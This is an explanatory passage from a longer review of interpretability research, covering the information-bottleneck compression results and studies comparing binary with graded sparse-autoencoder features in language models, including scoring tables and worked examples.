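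The clustering of same-class inputs has held up best of the original observation's parts. Saxe and colleagues also confirmed a narrower form of compression. When only some of the inputs mattered for the task, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant ones, even while their total information about the input increased. This happened as the network learned the task, not in a separate later phase. The general claims, that networks pass through a compression phase and that this phase makes them generalise, did not hold up.

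### Binary and graded features in language models

Researchers who study language models now often look for features in combinations of units, because many units each respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce another model's activations. It has very many hidden units, called features, but only a few can be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable concept.

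Ordinary features are graded, and their weak activations often have a different meaning from their strong ones. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature in the small language model SmolLM2-135M whose strongest 70% of activations occur in the documentation text of Python programs. Its weaker activations occur in all sorts of other text. They tried to remove this ambiguity by making the features binary:

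reconstruction = W_dec · Binarise(TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)) + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations to reproduce. The encoder weights W_enc and biases b_enc give each feature a value. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to 0, and Binarise replaces every positive value with 1. The decoder weights W_dec and biases b_dec turn the active features back into activations. Binarise is a step function, so training uses a substitute slope, in this case a sigmoid's.

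Most of their experiments used a variant called a transcoder, which takes the input of a block of units and learns to predict the block's output. They compared binary and graded versions in two ways. They replaced the original output in the language model with each version's output and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They also measured interpretability by having a second language model describe a feature from examples, then use the description to predict where the feature would be active.

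The binary version reproduced the activations less accurately than the graded version did, and it increased the language model's prediction error more. Quirke and colleagues plotted these results as curves without giving exact figures.

The binary version had higher interpretability scores in SmolLM2-1.7B, the larger model they studied. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect predictions. In detection, the prediction is whether a passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, it is whether a highlighted token does. The weighted averages give more weight to features that are active more often.

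| Score | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Half of the test passages activate the feature, so predicting "active" every time would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667. The graded features' detection scores are hardly better than this baseline. The binary features' unweighted scores are well above it, but their weighted detection score is not much higher. These results also come from a single training run.

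Quirke and colleagues trained three runs of each version on the smaller model. Binary features scored as well as graded ones or better without weighting, but often scored worse with it. Some binary features were active on a large share of tokens, in one case more than half, and were hard to interpret. No graded feature was active on more than 10% of tokens.

A few such features can change a weighted average considerably. Suppose 99 features are each active on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one feature is active on 50% and scores 0.5. The unweighted average is 0.896, but weighting by how often each feature is active lowers it to 0.77.

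Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information in weak activations had moved into these frequent features. Extra binary features can encode magnitude. Suppose a graded feature has a strength of 1 for some tokens and 3 for others. One binary feature has to contribute the same amount each time, so its best compromise is 2, which is wrong by 1 in both cases. Two binary features that contribute 1 and 2 can reproduce both strengths exactly if the first is on for all of these tokens and the second is on only for the strong ones. But they use two of the k available places, and neither has a simpler meaning than the original feature.

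High scores don't guarantee that a binary feature follows its description. One feature with perfect scores was described as "the verb 'search' or its variants", but Quirke and colleagues found several places where the word occurred and the feature was off. The test didn't reveal this because it took its inactive examples at random, and few of them contained the word. When they switched off groups of features with different scores, the two groups with very high scores had a larger effect on the language model's predictions, while the other groups all had about the same effect.

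On one practical task, identifying a concept in text from a small number of features, binary features were more accurate than graded ones in three of the four layers tested. Their accuracy was 66.9% against 60.3% in layer 9, for example, but only 64.5% against 69.4% in the first layer. Quirke and colleagues still don't recommend binary features for most purposes. They suggest combining binary and graded features, since some concepts are matters of degree.

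Whether features are active too often may depend on the method. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Ordinary sparse autoencoders had features that were strongly active on most inputs, but its binary autoencoder did not. The paper attributes the difference to how the method enforces sparsity and calculates activation strength. Not all of the binary autoencoder's features were interpretable, though, and one that seemed to stand for common auxiliary verbs and determiners had an interpretability score of 0.

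*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tested binary values inside language models with few nonzero weights. The researchers inserted a function at every node, meaning each individual value that the model's parts read or write. During training, this function gradually changed from the identity, which leaves a value unchanged, to a step. The researchers then measured how much the model's performance dropped. Models with more nonzero weights were generally easier to make binary, even though having fewer nonzero weights made the models easier to understand in other ways.

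Some nodes were understandable but did not seem to work as switches. One node in a bracket-counting task took one value for text outside a list, another inside a list and a third inside a nested list. A single threshold can't separate all three values, as with one of the units that Lu and colleagues analysed. The values of other nodes kept growing through a text, which led the model to attend more to recent tokens.
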